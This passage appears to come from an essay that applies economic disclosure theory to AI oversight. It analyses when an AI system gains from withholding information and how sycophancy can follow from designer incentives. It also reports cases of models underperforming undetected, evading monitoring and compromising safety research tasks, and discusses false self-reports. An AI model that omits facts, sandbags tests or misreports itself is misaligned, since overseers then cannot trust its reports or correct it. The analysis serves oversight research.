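An AI system could still gain by withholding information if its reward depended on a pass mark. If half of the graders checked whether a report is helpful and half checked whether it is candid, a vague report that just passed both tests would get a higher reward than one that excelled on only one, as with A and B when the bar was low. Release decisions are similar, because an overseer either releases a system or does not. But it is unknown whether any current system cares about release, and a payoff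 that exists only during training may not describe what the system pursues later.

For AI products, the incentive to keep users coming back may matter more. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman's and Milgrom's argument to AI and treats any output that makes a model's answers easier for users to check as verifiable disclosure. It argues that designers, whose payoff depends on users returning, can instead increase use through sycophancy and cues that inspire trust. On this account, neither the designer nor the system has a reason to be clear with a user who does not penalize vague answers. The argument is theoretical and does not measure how much of the sycophancy in current products comes from this incentive.

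### Objections to treating an AI system as a sender

An overseer can test a system, so it does not have to rely on the system's own account. An employer rarely has as much access to an applicant. Tests give the overseer information, but they do not necessarily lead a silent system to disclose. In the earlier example of A and B with square-root payoffs, suppose that the two are equally common and that the overseer uncovers a silent sender's type with some probability.

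| Chance that a test reveals the type | Value of silence if the overseer then responds to the true type | Value of silence if the overseer then gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 20% | 0.666 | 0.566 |
| 50% | 0.604 | 0.354 |
| 90% | 0.521 | 0.071 |

Disclosure is worth 0.5 in every row. In the middle column, silence is better whenever the chance of a test is below 100 per cent, because a sender whom the test exposes is no worse off than one who disclosed. In the last column, the overseer has committed to penalizing omissions that a test uncovers, and A and B disclose once the chance of a test exceeds 29 per cent. So an overseer who tests but never penalizes omissions learns only what the tests reveal.

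Testing also depends on the system's cooperation, so if a system can underperform or compromise tasks, its test results are partly its own report about itself. Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. According to Simula, the UK AI Safety Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

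Another objection is that a model's omissions come from training, not calculation. A model trained to write confident summaries may leave out its errors without any expectation about the overseer. Developers can also cause an omission directly. Simula found that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. If the model does not mention this limit, the developer chose that omission.

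Senders may not need to calculate an equilibrium to reach it. The streetcar companies of the 1890s disclosed more as they learned, and training could push a model in the same direction. This works only if graders treat a missing fact as bad news, since a grader who rewards a clean summary teaches the model to leave facts out. The game with the hidden standard suggests that models respond to information about how others will judge them. But the extra sentence also told the model how to win, so it may have just understood the task better.

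The most serious objection is that a system's reports are rarely verifiable. If the overseer cannot tell a true report from a false one, a bad system can copy a good one's report, and there is no reason for reports to unravel. The overseer can respond by relying only on claims it can check, such as those about logged actions, and by choosing at random which ones to check, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. This protects the overseer against false claims about recorded behaviour, but there is no equivalent of A's certificate for how a system would behave in a new situation.

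### A verdict on each condition

The table separates what researchers have measured from what remains conjecture.

| Condition | Developer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The sender knows its own attributes | Mostly yes before release, less so afterwards. Documented in particular cases. | Partly, for simple behaviour. Measured on models from 2024. Knowledge of its own safety is conjecture. |
| The receiver can check its claims | Mostly no. Measured on a large set of published results. | Yes for logged actions, rarely for future behaviour. False declarations measured in one model. |
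| The sender can choose silence | Yes, on most items. Measured. The law narrows the choice but leaves the developer to write its own framework. | It can omit facts, as tests have shown. That it does so to gain from the overseer's response is conjecture. |
| The sender does not know the receiver's weights | Partly. Some receivers publish their criteria. That uncertainty causes silence is conjecture. | Gaps in specifications are measured. That the system is uncertain about the weights is conjecture. |
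| The payoff is concave or pass-or-fail | Conjecture, with weak evidence of a threshold among five large companies. | Conjecture. Training on average reward points towards risk neutrality, unless rewards have a pass mark. |
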